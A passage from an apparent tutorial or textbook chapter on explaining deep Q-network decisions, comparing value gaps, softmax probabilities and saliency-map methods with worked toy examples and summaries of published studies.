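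One remedy is to average the choice over many states in which some of the features vary. This turns the zeros and ones into a fraction that a method can divide among the features. Beechey and colleagues explain behaviour this way. The more common approach is to replace the choice with a smoother quantity, usually the value gap or a softmax probability.

### The value gap needs a named rival

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, explain the gap between two actions' predicted values. They argue that showing someone the two values gives little insight into the agent's preference. They call an explanation sound if its parts add up to the gap. The total is then positive exactly when the agent prefers the first action, so they regard a sound explanation as a certificate for that preference. Soundness is a useful minimum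 requirement, but it is easy to meet because there are usually many ways to divide a gap into parts.

The car has three actions, so braking has two rivals:

Q(brake) − Q(keep going) = −3 + 10o = 7

Q(brake) − Q(move left) = −2 + 6l = 4

The obstacle entirely explains why the car braked instead of keeping going, and the traffic on the left entirely explains why it braked instead of moving over. Moving left is the runner-up, so the explanation from a system that always compares the chosen action with the runner-up would include only the traffic. That explanation would be correct, but most passengers would not have asked why the car didn't move left.

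*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, defines contrastive explanations as ones that explain why an agent chose one behaviour over another. A person who asks such a question names the rival action. When nobody has named one, it seems best to report the gap for every rival that would have the highest value after a plausible change in the inputs, which in the car's case means both rivals.

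The gap can also be measured by subtracting the highest of the other action values, whichever action that belongs to. This version is positive exactly when the car brakes, whatever the inputs, but a change in it no longer divides into exact shares for each feature, as the linear formulas would otherwise allow. On an empty road the gap is 5 − 8 = −3, and with both features at 1 it is 5 − 1 = 4, a rise of 7. If the obstacle appears first, it adds 1 and the traffic adds 6, but if the traffic appears first, it adds nothing and the obstacle adds all 7. Each action value depends on at most one feature, but the order still matters because the best rival changes along the way.

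Averaging over the rivals avoids this problem, since the average of linear formulas is also linear. The car's average gap is −2.5 + 5o + 3l, which includes both features. But an average gives equal weight to actions the agent would never come close to choosing. A DQN with 18 outputs has 17 rivals for every choice, and a feature could get a large share of the average gap just by making several terrible actions worse. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) instead proposes training a model to produce saliency maps, on the principle that the features in a rival action's map should push the agent away from the action it chose.

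Explaining an action's advantage also requires a rival action. Dispoto and colleagues define the advantage as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from following the policy in state s, and they argue that it contains information about why one action is better than the others. Shaping leaves the advantage unchanged because it subtracts Φ(s) from both terms. For a greedy agent, though, V(s) is the value of the chosen action, so that action's advantage is zero in every state and there is nothing to attribute. Any other action's advantage is the negative of the value gap between the chosen action and that one.

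### The softmax depends on reward scale

The softmax turns the action values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest value. Adding f(s) to every action value multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the softmax ignores shaping, as the value gap does. It is also smooth, and it includes every rival. Its gradient with respect to a feature x shows how:

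∂P(a)/∂x = (1/τ) · P(a) · Σ P(b) · ∂[Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)]/∂x

This is a weighted combination of x's effects on all the gaps, where each rival's weight is its probability. The weights depend on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 10 divides every action value by 10, which brings the probabilities closer together but doesn't change the greedy policy. With τ = 1, the results for the car are as follows.

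| | Original rewards | Rewards divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Gradient for traffic on the left | 0.106 | 0.086 |
| Gradient for the obstacle | 0.009 | 0.106 |

With the original rewards, the traffic seems about twelve times as important as the obstacle. With the smaller rewards that result from the change of units, the obstacle seems slightly more important. The car still brakes, and in exactly the same states. With the original rewards, moving left is about 20 times as probable as keeping going, so the explanation is mostly about moving left. With the smaller rewards, the two alternatives have similar weights.

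Multiplying the rewards by 10 instead would make the probability of braking almost exactly 1. All its gradients would then be close to zero, which is the same problem as with the gradients of the choice itself.

An explanation based on the softmax should therefore state the temperature and the reward scale. Puri and colleagues use a softmax without a temperature in their saliency score, so the same chess evaluation could give different saliency maps depending on whether it is expressed in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. The objection does not apply to an agent that draws its actions from a softmax, because the temperature is part of its policy and the action probabilities are the behaviour to be explained.

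### The case for explaining the value

Explaining the action value is still useful because, unlike the other targets, it can show what the agent treats as good or bad about its situation. *Understanding RL Vision* examines a model trained to play the video game CoinRun. It attributes the model's value function to features that detect objects in the game, and sorts the results into "good news" and "bad news". A developer would want to know if a dangerous object showed up as good news, even if the agent chose a sensible action in that frame.

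Behaviour alone does not contain this information. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of the reward function one could recover from different sources, given unlimited data. The action values determine the expected reward of every action in every state, leaving open only how that reward is split among the possible next states. A softmax policy with a known temperature also leaves potential-based shaping undetermined. The full set of optimal policies leaves even more open, including the scale of the rewards. An explanation based only on choices could not distinguish the two agents in the corridor, although one was trained with extra rewards at every step.

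A feature that raises every action value in a state by the same amount cancels out of the gap between any two of them, but it may have decided an earlier choice. Q-learning's update includes the highest action value in the next state, so the feature also raises the value of the action that leads there. White's queen is irrelevant to the bishop move, but its effect on the value of the position could explain why the engine avoided losing the queen ten moves earlier.

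There are also practical reasons to explain the value itself. If the car's three action values were −50, −51 and −52, a supervisor who saw only the gap of 1 would probably think the decision was routine, and would need the values to see that the car predicts a poor return whatever it does. The value of the chosen action is also easier to check, because it can be compared with the return the agent goes on to collect. Checking the gap also requires the return from the rival action, which only a simulator or a second attempt from the same state can provide.

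Readers of such an explanation need to know whether the designers shaped the reward. In the corridor, the shaped agent's value is the expected return plus the number of steps to the exit, so an attribution of that value mixes the expected return with the shaping term. If the potential function Φ was recorded, adding Φ(s) to every action value before computing the attribution removes the shaping term.

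## What changes when the values come from a neural network

A deep Q-network (DQN) chooses actions by the same greedy rule as the warehouse robot's linear model. But a network has no fixed weight for each feature, and the errors in its value estimates are often larger than the differences between the actions' estimated values. Both make it harder to say what a feature contributed to a choice.

### Formulas that are exact only nearby

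The hidden units in Mnih and colleagues' DQN are rectified linear units. Each one outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). Researchers call a set of inputs with the same on-off pattern an activation region. Within a region, every layer is a linear function of the layer before it, so every action value is a linear function of the features. The value gap therefore splits into a constant and one term per feature, exactly as in a linear model, and the gradient of the gap gives the weights.

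Suppose the warehouse robot now has a small network, which has learned this gap between delivering and recharging:

−2 + 4b − 2d − 10 · max(0, 0.85 − b)

As before, b is the battery charge and d is the distance. The last term comes from a hidden unit that turns on when the charge falls below 0.85. At b = 0.9 and d = 0.5 this unit is off, so the gap is 0.6 and the weights are 4 and −2, the same as in the linear model. The next table shows what happens at lower charges with d still at 0.5.

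| Battery charge | Gap according to the formula at 0.90 | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

A supervisor who relied on the first formula would expect the robot to start recharging at a charge of 0.75, but it does so at about 0.82.

The terms can also jump at a boundary where the gap does not. Below 0.85 the formula becomes −10.5 + 14b − 2d. At a charge of 0.86, the gap is 0.44 and the battery term is 3.44. At 0.84, the battery term has more than tripled to 11.76, but the gap is still 0.26 because the constant has fallen from −2 to −10.5. The robot delivers in both cases, surely for the same reason.

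One can check how far a formula holds by changing the input gradually until a hidden unit switches. In a DQN, a small change is usually enough. The last hidden layer alone has 256 units and so 2²⁵⁶ possible on-off patterns (about 10⁷⁷), although real screens produce only a tiny fraction of them. The formula for a region gives the effect of making a few pixels slightly brighter. But people usually want to know what the agent would have done if the enemy had not been there, and erasing an enemy is likely to switch many units at once, so the formula would no longer apply.

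### Credit for features that work together

Features can also interact, as battery and dirt did in the office robot's table. For a more extreme case, let b be that robot's battery charge and d the amount of dirt within reach, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the gap between cleaning and driving to the dock is

bd − 0.25

The gap is −0.25 when the battery is empty and there is no dirt, so the robot goes to the dock. It is 0.75 when the battery is full and there is plenty of dirt, so the robot cleans. We want to divide this rise of 1 between the two features.

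The feature that changes last gets credit for the whole increase of 1 in the gap. If the battery changes first, the gap stays at −0.25 because there is still nothing to clean, and the dirt then adds 1. If the dirt changes first, the battery adds 1. The Shapley value, which a later section explains, averages over the two orders and gives each feature 0.5. This is a sensible convention, but other conventions also give credits that add up to 1.

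Gradients don't determine how much of the rise in bd is due to each feature either. The partial derivative of bd is d with respect to the battery b, and b with respect to the dirt d. At the starting point both derivatives are zero, so neither feature seems to matter. At the end point both are 1, and multiplying each by its feature's change and adding the results gives 2, twice the actual rise.

A single rectified unit, max(0, b + d − 1), equals bd whenever b and d are each 0 or 1, so a network can produce the same disagreement over credit without multiplying its inputs.

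One can print every entry of a table, and an additive model with pair terms limits interactions to two features at a time. An ordinary network has no such limit, so with ten features, each of the 1,023 combinations of one or more could have its own effect. An attribution with ten numbers divides all of these effects among single features, so it must leave out most of that structure.

### Errors larger than the gap

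Even an exact division of the gap explains only the learned values, which may be wrong. Let ε be the largest difference between any of the agent's estimates and the corresponding optimal action value. The chosen action's estimate could be ε too high and the rival's ε too low, so the true gap could be 2ε smaller than the estimated gap. The greedy action is therefore certain to be the best only if the estimated gap exceeds 2ε.

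The linear warehouse robot's estimates of 9.0 and 8.4 pass this test if every estimate is off by less than 0.3. The office robot from the first section preferred cleaning by 2.34 to 2.30, so its errors would need to be below 0.02, which is less than 1 per cent of either value.

A wrong choice is not necessarily a costly one. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier result that small errors in the values cannot lead to arbitrarily bad greedy behaviour, and extended it to Q-learning. For errors in action values, the loss in return is at most

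2ε/(1 − γ)

A greedy choice can be up to 2ε worse than the best action, and the agent may make such a mistake at every step. The total discounted loss is therefore at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, this bound is 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) for errors in state values, which is 1.98 with the same numbers.

An agent that repeatedly chooses between two buttons can actually lose this much. Button A gives a reward of 0.02 and button B gives none. With a discount factor of 0.99, always pressing A gives a return of 2, while pressing B once and A from then on gives 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, a gap of 0.02. If the estimate for A is 0.01 too low and the estimate for B is 0.01 too high, both are 1.99. An agent that breaks ties in favour of B will then press B forever and get a return of 0 instead of 2.

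In this example, the value gap of 0.02 is the return lost by pressing B once, whereas always pressing B loses 2. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) make the same point in *Increasing the Action Gap*, with an agent that can eat cake for an immediate reward at the risk of ending up in a permanently bad state. The value of eating cake is calculated as if the agent eats it once and abstains afterward, but an agent that wrongly prefers cake will eat it every time, which is worse than the value suggests. So if an explanation describes the gap as the loss from taking the rival action, readers should know that it means the loss from a single deviation.

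Most agents do much better than the worst case. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) studied why agents often perform almost optimally while their values are still far from correct. He proved a bound on the performance loss that shrinks in proportion to ε to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is larger when fewer states have nearly tied actions. If ζ is 1, halving the errors divides the bound by four. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the values are accurate. Even if a DQN plays well, an attribution of its value may be partly an attribution of the errors in that value.

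### Why the maximum makes values too high

Some of these errors are systematic. Q-learning's update uses the highest action value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0 and each estimate has independent standard normal noise, so it is typically off by about 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. The update passes this excess, multiplied by γ, to the previous state.

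The bias is strongest when the action values are close together, as Bellemare and colleagues also note. With the same noise, it is 0.56 for two equally good actions but only about 0.01 if one is truly better by 3, because noise then rarely changes which estimate is higher.

Overestimation cancels out of the gap if it raises all the action values in a state equally, but it can also favour one action over another. Suppose one action leads to a state with ten equally good options and another leads to a state with a single option, and all the true values are 0. With γ = 0.9 and the noise described above, the first action will look better by about 1.4 on average. An attribution would trace this preference to whichever features lead the network to expect the state with ten options. This would describe the network correctly, but a reader would probably look for a reason in the task, even though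 the task gives no reason to prefer either action.

Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation bias by using one set of estimates to pick the best next action and another to value it. If noise in the first set causes an action to be picked, that same noise doesn't inflate the action's value. Double DQN applies this idea to DQN.

### Why the gaps are often small

Near-ties are common in video games and robotics because each action lasts such a short time. A single poor action has little effect because the agent can correct it almost immediately. An Atari frame lasts a sixtieth of a second, and agents typically choose an action every four frames. Bellemare and colleagues also studied a simulated bicycle whose rider acts every hundredth of a second, so a successful ride takes 50,000 steps or more.

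In the corridor from the previous section, with a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, stepping towards the exit from one step away was worth 10, which was 1.9 more than stepping back. If we divide each step into ten shorter ones and adjust the discount to keep the same rate per second, stepping towards the exit from the same place is worth about 9.1, but the gap falls to about 0.19. If each of the network's estimates can be off by up to 0.1, the agent is certain to choose the right direction with the original steps, but not with the shorter ones.

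Bellemare and colleagues propose making the gaps larger. Their version of advantage learning, a method Baird introduced in 1999, subtracts α[V(s) − Q(s,a)] from the target of each update, where V(s) is the highest action value in the state and 0 ≤ α < 1. The term in brackets is zero for the best action, so its target doesn't change. The worse another action is, the more its target is reduced.

The tests of this change covered 60 Atari games, with ten trials per game and the rest of the DQN unchanged. Scores were significantly better than the DQN's in 37 games and significantly worse in one. In an episode of Space Invaders, the gaps between action values were much wider than the DQN's, and the values were lower and more realistic.

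If the values are stored exactly, we can work out what this does to an explanation. The learned values settle at

Q(s,a)/(1 − α) − αV(s)/(1 − α)

where Q and V are the best achievable values. This multiplies every action value by a positive constant and adds a function of the state, so it is one of the transformations from the previous section that leave the greedy policy unchanged. With α = 0.9, every gap is ten times as wide, and the values of the rejected actions no longer estimate their returns. Someone who reads a gap of 3 as three points of expected reward would be wrong by a factor of ten.

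The benefit is that the network's errors don't necessarily grow along with the gaps, so fewer of them reverse the order of the actions.

### Policy churn

An update to a network can change the values of all states, unlike an update to a table. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this changes the greedy action. They compared each network's greedy actions with those of a copy one update older, using states from the agent's stored experience in 15 Atari games.

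The greedy action changed in about 9 per cent of states per update for DoubleDQN and in about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 stored steps. At 10 per cent per update, the greedy action in an average state changes a million times over ten million updates. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take for the greedy action to change in a tenth of all states. The median answer was 1,000, but the correct answer is about one.

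Longer training does not stop the greedy action from changing. In Pong, each update still changed it in about 5 per cent of states late in training, when the agent's performance had stopped improving and was arguably optimal.

Schaul and colleagues ran a series of experiments to find the cause.

| Change to the agent or its training | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| Offer all 18 actions in every game, many of them redundant | Little change |
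| Keep the distribution of training data fixed | Stays high |
| Train on observed returns instead of estimated ones | Stays high |
| Widen the gaps with advantage learning | Falls substantially |
| Replace deep learning with a linear model | Falls dramatically |

"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" concludes that churn, the rapid change of greedy actions during training, probably requires both a noisy learning process and a network in which each update can affect every state. Small gaps between action values seem to make it worse. Most of the changes were between actions with different effects, but many of them can't have affected the score much, because the agents still played well.

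*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how a change to one action value spreads to others. When an update corrects the value of action a in state s, the value of another action in another state changes by approximately the product of three numbers: the step size, the error being corrected, and a measure of how far the two values depend on the same weights in the same direction. Action values for two screens that look unrelated to a person may depend on many of the same weights. The changes also add up over many updates. In experiments on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the share of states where the greedy action differed between an earlier and a later copy of the network grew with the number of updates between them.

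One way to reduce churn is to penalise changes in the network's outputs on a second batch of states, separate from the one it is learning from. This significantly reduced churn in Breakout and improved scores across the simplified games, so at least some churn seems to be harmful. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) gives an example of harmful generalisation in PPO, which learns its policy directly with the help of a value network. In a grid world with four rooms, the value network generalised wrongly, and the agent learned to avoid a room on the optimal route.

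Churn may also help the agent explore. Schaul and colleagues found that DoubleDQN still learned well in many games when they removed its random moves after a short initial phase, because the constantly changing greedy policy tried enough different actions. When they also had the agent act on a copy of the network that they updated only occasionally, performance collapsed in most games. So a strange move in a training log may be the greedy action of a network that would have chosen differently one update later, rather than a random move or a lasting preference.

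### When a tiny change reverses the reason

Near-ties are a particular problem for explanations in words. Suppose the linear warehouse robot has a charge of 0.76 and a distance of 0.5, and one more training update lowers the learned weight for the battery from 4 to 3.9.

| Term in the gap | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Battery | 3.04 | 2.96 |
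| Distance | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | 0.04 | −0.04 |

The update changes no term by more than 0.08, but the robot switches from delivering to recharging. Before the update, only the battery term favours delivering, so a system that names the main feature behind each choice would report that the robot delivered because its battery was well charged. After the update, the same system would report that the robot recharged because the destination was far away.

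The shares in this example are stable, and only the sentence based on them reverses. An explanation that listed all the terms and their total of 0.04 would have shown that the decision was close. In a network, the shares can also be unstable, because an update can change which hidden units are on.

Once the weights are fixed, an agent has one greedy action in each state, apart from exact ties, and the explanation of that action can be perfectly faithful. But stopping training one update earlier might have changed the action in up to a tenth of the states. It would then be a mistake to treat the explanation as evidence about the task or the reward function. A simple precaution is to save the last few dozen versions of the network and check how many of them produce the same action with the same explanation.

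Training the agent again from scratch is a harder test. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out that separate training runs often produce agents with similar returns but different behaviour. For agents that draw their actions from a softmax, they prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs' action probabilities in a state is at most 2D/τ, where D is the largest difference between the runs' action values in that state and τ is the temperature both use. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

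With a disagreement of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the limit is 0.2, so the two agents behave much alike. With a temperature of 0.01, the limit is 20, which is too large to matter in practice. The policy becomes greedy as the temperature approaches zero, so a greedy agent has no comparable limit, and any disagreement larger than the gap could reverse its choice.

Hussing and colleagues use this result to set the temperature during training, raising it in states where the estimates of two value networks, trained side by side, differ. Across 18 continuous-control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by two orders of magnitude without lowering performance, although learning took somewhat more data. The higher temperature also makes more of each action a random draw, which no input can explain.

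### What the hidden layers contain

Since the inputs often interact, researchers have also tried to interpret the hidden layers, where the network has already combined them. In 2016, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor plotted the activity of the last hidden layer in DQNs as a two-dimensional map, in which states that activate the units in similar ways lie close together. They concluded that the networks group states hierarchically. A person still has to work out what the states in a group have in common, and may get it wrong.

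Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, tried to get that information from the network itself. They built a DQN variant that compares its hidden representation of the screen with a set of learned reference points, each tied to one action and one level of return. The representations formed clear clusters around these points, while those of an ordinary DoubleDQN were not easily separable. They also trained a decoder to turn hidden representations back into images, to see which images corresponded to, for example, "move right and expect a return of 25".

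For Ms. Pac-Man, the images showed yellow blobs in many different places, which Annasamy and Sycara took to be positions of Pac-Man that the network had memorised. They describe the learned features as "extremely shallow" and found that the agent easily overfitted to the games it had seen in training. If they are right, the agent made many of its moves because Pac-Man was in a familiar spot, and an explanation involving ghosts and escape routes would overstate what the network had learned.

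This evidence has limits. The decoder was not trained on the reference points, so it may cause some of the blur. The best agreement score between the agent's actions and those suggested by the decoded images was only about 31 per cent. The network also has an unusual design, and an ordinary DQN might learn different features.

More recent work connects the hidden units to objects on the screen, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) start with the units in the last hidden layer that together account for at least 90 per cent of an output. They trace each unit back to the pixels and add up the results for each object. They repeat this on the same 50 screens throughout training to show how the agent's reliance on each object develops. Because the screens don't change, any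 change in the results must come from the weights.

Beylier and colleagues applied the method to DQN and three other algorithms in four Atari games, and found that different algorithms rely on different objects. They also describe an earlier study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, which tracked a DQN's reliance on objects in Breakout and linked the emergence of its strategy to how deep the network was and how much experience it stored. Averages over objects and screens should be less sensitive to churn than an explanation of a single move, but they are less useful for explaining why the agent made that move.

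Selecting hidden units by their contribution to an output raises the same problem as attributing an action value. A unit with an activity of 5 and a weight of 0.8 for both of two actions adds 4 to each action value and nothing to the gap between them. Another unit, with an activity of 1 and weights of 0.3 and −0.3, adds only 0.3 to the chosen action's value but 0.6 to the gap. A method that kept the largest contributors to the chosen action's value would keep the first unit and might drop the second. To explain the choice, one would rank the units by their activity multiplied by the difference between their two weights before tracing them back to the screen.

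## Gradient and perturbation maps

Gradient methods draw a saliency map by calculating how fast one of the agent's outputs changes as each input changes. Perturbation methods alter part of the input, run the agent again and measure how much the output changes. Both work on an action value, a value gap or a softmax probability. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out that researchers often draw maps of an action value without considering that it also reflects the value of the state.

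The linear warehouse robot is a useful test case because we already know which inputs affect its choice. At a charge of 0.9, a distance of 0.5 and a parcel value of 1, its action values are 9.0 for delivering and 8.4 for recharging. Lowering the parcel value to 0 takes 2.0 off both action values, so the robot still delivers. Lowering the charge to 0.5 also takes 2.0 off the value of delivering, but only 0.4 off the value of recharging, so the robot recharges instead. A map that explains the choice should therefore highlight the charge and not the parcel value.

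### Gradients

The simplest map is the gradient of an action value with respect to the input, calculated at the current state:

w = ∂Q(s,a)/∂s

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, derive the gradient map from a linear approximation of the action value near the current screen. Each entry of w is the weight of one pixel, so a slight change in a pixel with a large weight would change the action value a lot.

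For the warehouse robot, the gradients are the weights, so the parcel appears in a map of Q(deliver) but not in a map of the value gap.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew gradient maps for a network that separates the two targets. Its early layers feed two streams. One outputs a single number V(s) for the state, and the other outputs a number A(s,a) for each action. The last step combines them:

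Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (average of A over all actions)

"Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning" mapped the absolute gradients of V(s), and of A(s,a) for the action with the highest advantage, with respect to the input frames in the driving game Enduro. The V map highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The A map showed little when the road ahead was clear, but highlighted a car directly in front. This is the desired separation, since distant cars affect the agent's expected return, while a car just ahead affects which way it should steer. The published example covers only two moments in one game.

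Wang and colleagues also report numbers that show why a map of Q(s,a) can be misleading. For a double DQN trained on Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, but the average gap between the values of the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. The two actions therefore had nearly all of their value in common.

How the network combines its streams affects what the A map means. The network subtracts the mean output of its advantage stream, so A is the difference between an action's value and the average value of all actions, including that one. Wang and colleagues considered subtracting the maximum instead, but preferred the mean because it made training more stable. Subtracting the maximum would set the chosen action's advantage to zero in every state, so that action's map would be blank.

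Adding the same function of the state to every output of the A stream doesn't change any action value, because subtracting the average removes that function. A gradient map of the raw output could therefore highlight pixels that have no effect on Q(s,a), so it is safer to subtract the average before taking the gradient.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only very small changes. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, covers the whole change from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies the result by how far each feature has moved. If G is the value gap between the chosen action and a named rival, feature i's share is

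(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The shares add up to G(x) − G(x′). In a linear model they equal the exact shares given earlier, so relative to a charge of 0.5, the battery's share is 1.6 and the parcel's is zero.

Integrated gradients improves on a plain gradient in the small network from the previous section, whose hidden unit turns on when the charge falls below 0.85. As the charge rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that robot's gap rises from −4.5 to 0.6. The gradient at 0.9 is 4, which over a change of 0.4 would give a rise of only 1.6. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line, which is 14 for the first seven-eighths and 4 for the rest. The average is 12.75, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives the correct rise of 5.1. For the office robot's gap of bd − 0.25, the method splits the rise of 1 equally between battery and dirt, whereas gradients at the two ends gave totals of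 0 and 2.

The map of a gap is the map of one action value minus the map of the other, so it is easy to compute for any named rival. It is harder to interpret when the gap is over whichever rival is best. For the self-driving car, integrated gradients follows a line from an empty road to one with an obstacle ahead and a full left lane. Along the first quarter of the line, the best alternative to braking is to keep going, and after that it is to move left. Integrated gradients therefore gives the obstacle 2.5 and the traffic 4.5. Shapley values, which average over the two orders in which these features could appear, give the obstacle 4 and the traffic 3. Both pairs add up to 7, but the two methods rank the features in opposite order.

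The baseline also causes problems. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied integrated gradients to DQNs with an all-zero baseline. In one of its versions of Pac-Man, the input is a set of grids of ones and zeros that mark where each kind of object is. An all-zero input is therefore a board with no Pac-Man on it, and the inputs interpolated between that baseline and the real board have fractional values where the ghosts are. Chen and colleagues note that such inputs may not be possible states of the game, and that a meaningful baseline could be very hard to find.

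They compared several kinds of map by how well each predicted the agent's move. They assigned each piece of food to the action it favoured most, then took a vote among the pieces near Pac-Man. Anything that favours all actions equally does not affect the vote. In the grid version, votes based on removing one feature at a time matched the greedy action in 66 per cent of frames. In the image version, the best match was only 37 per cent. Removing features one at a time gave the best votes in every game except Space Invaders, and integrated gradients did not give the best votes in any game.

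### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues turned to perturbation because gradients can point to changes with no physical meaning, such as patterns that would never appear in the game. Their method blurs a small patch of the screen:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + B · M

I is the current frame, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades with distance. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without deleting it. The score for the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the agent's preferences for all actions:

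½ Σ [π_a(I) − π_a(I′)]²

Here π_a is the preference for action a before the softmax. A second map uses the squared change in the critic's value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation at every fifth pixel across and down an 80 by 80 frame, which took 256 blurs.

This score explains the whole list of preferences rather than the chosen action. A blur that raised every preference by the same amount would get a positive score even though it left the agent's probabilities unchanged. Greydanus and colleagues used preferences because they gave sharper maps than probabilities.

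The obvious adaptation for a DQN, replacing the preferences with action values, is a bad idea because it can score irrelevant features above decisive ones. In the warehouse robot example, the parcel scores ½(2.0² + 2.0²) = 4.0 even though it cannot affect the choice. The battery, which determines the choice, scores ½(2.0² + 0.4²) = 2.08.

The blurring maps passed a useful test. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert and added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most probable action. Control agents saw random values in the same place. Both groups scored at or above human level and their behaviour looked the same, but in all three games the maps clearly showed which agents used the hints. When 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, 48 per cent thought the agent with hints had the more robust strategy, and 35 per cent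 chose the control. With the maps, 26 per cent chose the agent with hints and 58 per cent the control.

These agents learned to copy actions, so their outputs contained no estimate of future reward that could obscure the reasons for a choice. The test shows that blurring can find an input that directly determines the action, but not that a map of a DQN's values would separate the reasons for its choice from signs of high future reward.

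Interpreting a map of normal play is also less certain. Before a winning shot in Pong, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle but hardly the ball or anything else. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. This is plausible, but *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) concludes that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

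### Removing whole objects

Iyer and colleagues argue that maps of single pixels are unintelligible to people. They instead use image matching to find objects such as ghosts and cherries, paint over one object at a time with the background colour, and calculate

Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)

where s is the original screen, s′ is the screen without the object, and a is the chosen action. A positive score marks an object that raises the predicted return, and a negative score marks one that lowers it. The number of calculations grows only with the number of objects, so the method is cheap.

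A perturbation map of the chosen action's value can't distinguish the two changes in the warehouse robot example. Lowering either the parcel value or the charge reduces Q(deliver) from 9.0 to 7.0, so both features score 2.0.

The researchers tested their maps on 40 people who watched five-second clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. In the first task, participants decided whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just seen. They were right 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the second task, participants predicted the agent's next move, half of them using maps and half using ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0 per cent of the time and the screenshot group 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference.

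The maps did help in some clips. In one, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards a line of dots. Most participants who saw screenshots (75 per cent) expected it to turn left, while 60 per cent of those who saw maps correctly expected it to continue down. But participants with maps could not see the maze walls or identify the objects, so we don't know how well people would do with maps and screenshots together. The choice of target may also have limited the benefit, because the value of one action doesn't show how that action compares with the other directions.

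### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to leave out features that affect every action alike. It removes a feature and recalculates all the action values. It then measures how far the softmax probability of the chosen action a has fallen:

Δp = P(s,a) − P(s′,a)

It also measures how much the removal has changed the other actions relative to one another. For this, it applies a softmax to every action except a, before and after the removal, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two results. This gives the relevance term:

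K = 1/(1 + D)

K is 1 if the relative probabilities of the other actions stay the same, and it approaches 0 as they change more. The score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

For the warehouse robot, removing the parcel's value lowers both action values equally, so Δp and the score are both 0. Lowering the charge to 0.5 reduces the probability of delivering from 0.65 to 0.27. There is only one other action, so K is 1 and the score is 0.55. The next table compares the methods. Their scores are in different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

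| Method | What it explains | Score for parcel value | Score for battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring formula applied to action values | All the action values together | 4.0 | 2.08 |
| Object removal | Value of the chosen action | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients of the gap | Gap over a named rival | 0 | 1.6 |
| SARFA | Softmax probability of the chosen action, adjusted for relevance | 0 | 0.55 |

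SARFA gives the right answer here, but like any score based on a softmax with a fixed temperature, it depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 changes the robot's gap from 0.6 to 6 and the gap at the lower charge from −1 to −10, which raises the battery's score from 0.55 to about 1.00. Dividing the rewards by 10 instead lowers the score to about 0.08. The robot makes the same choices in all three cases.

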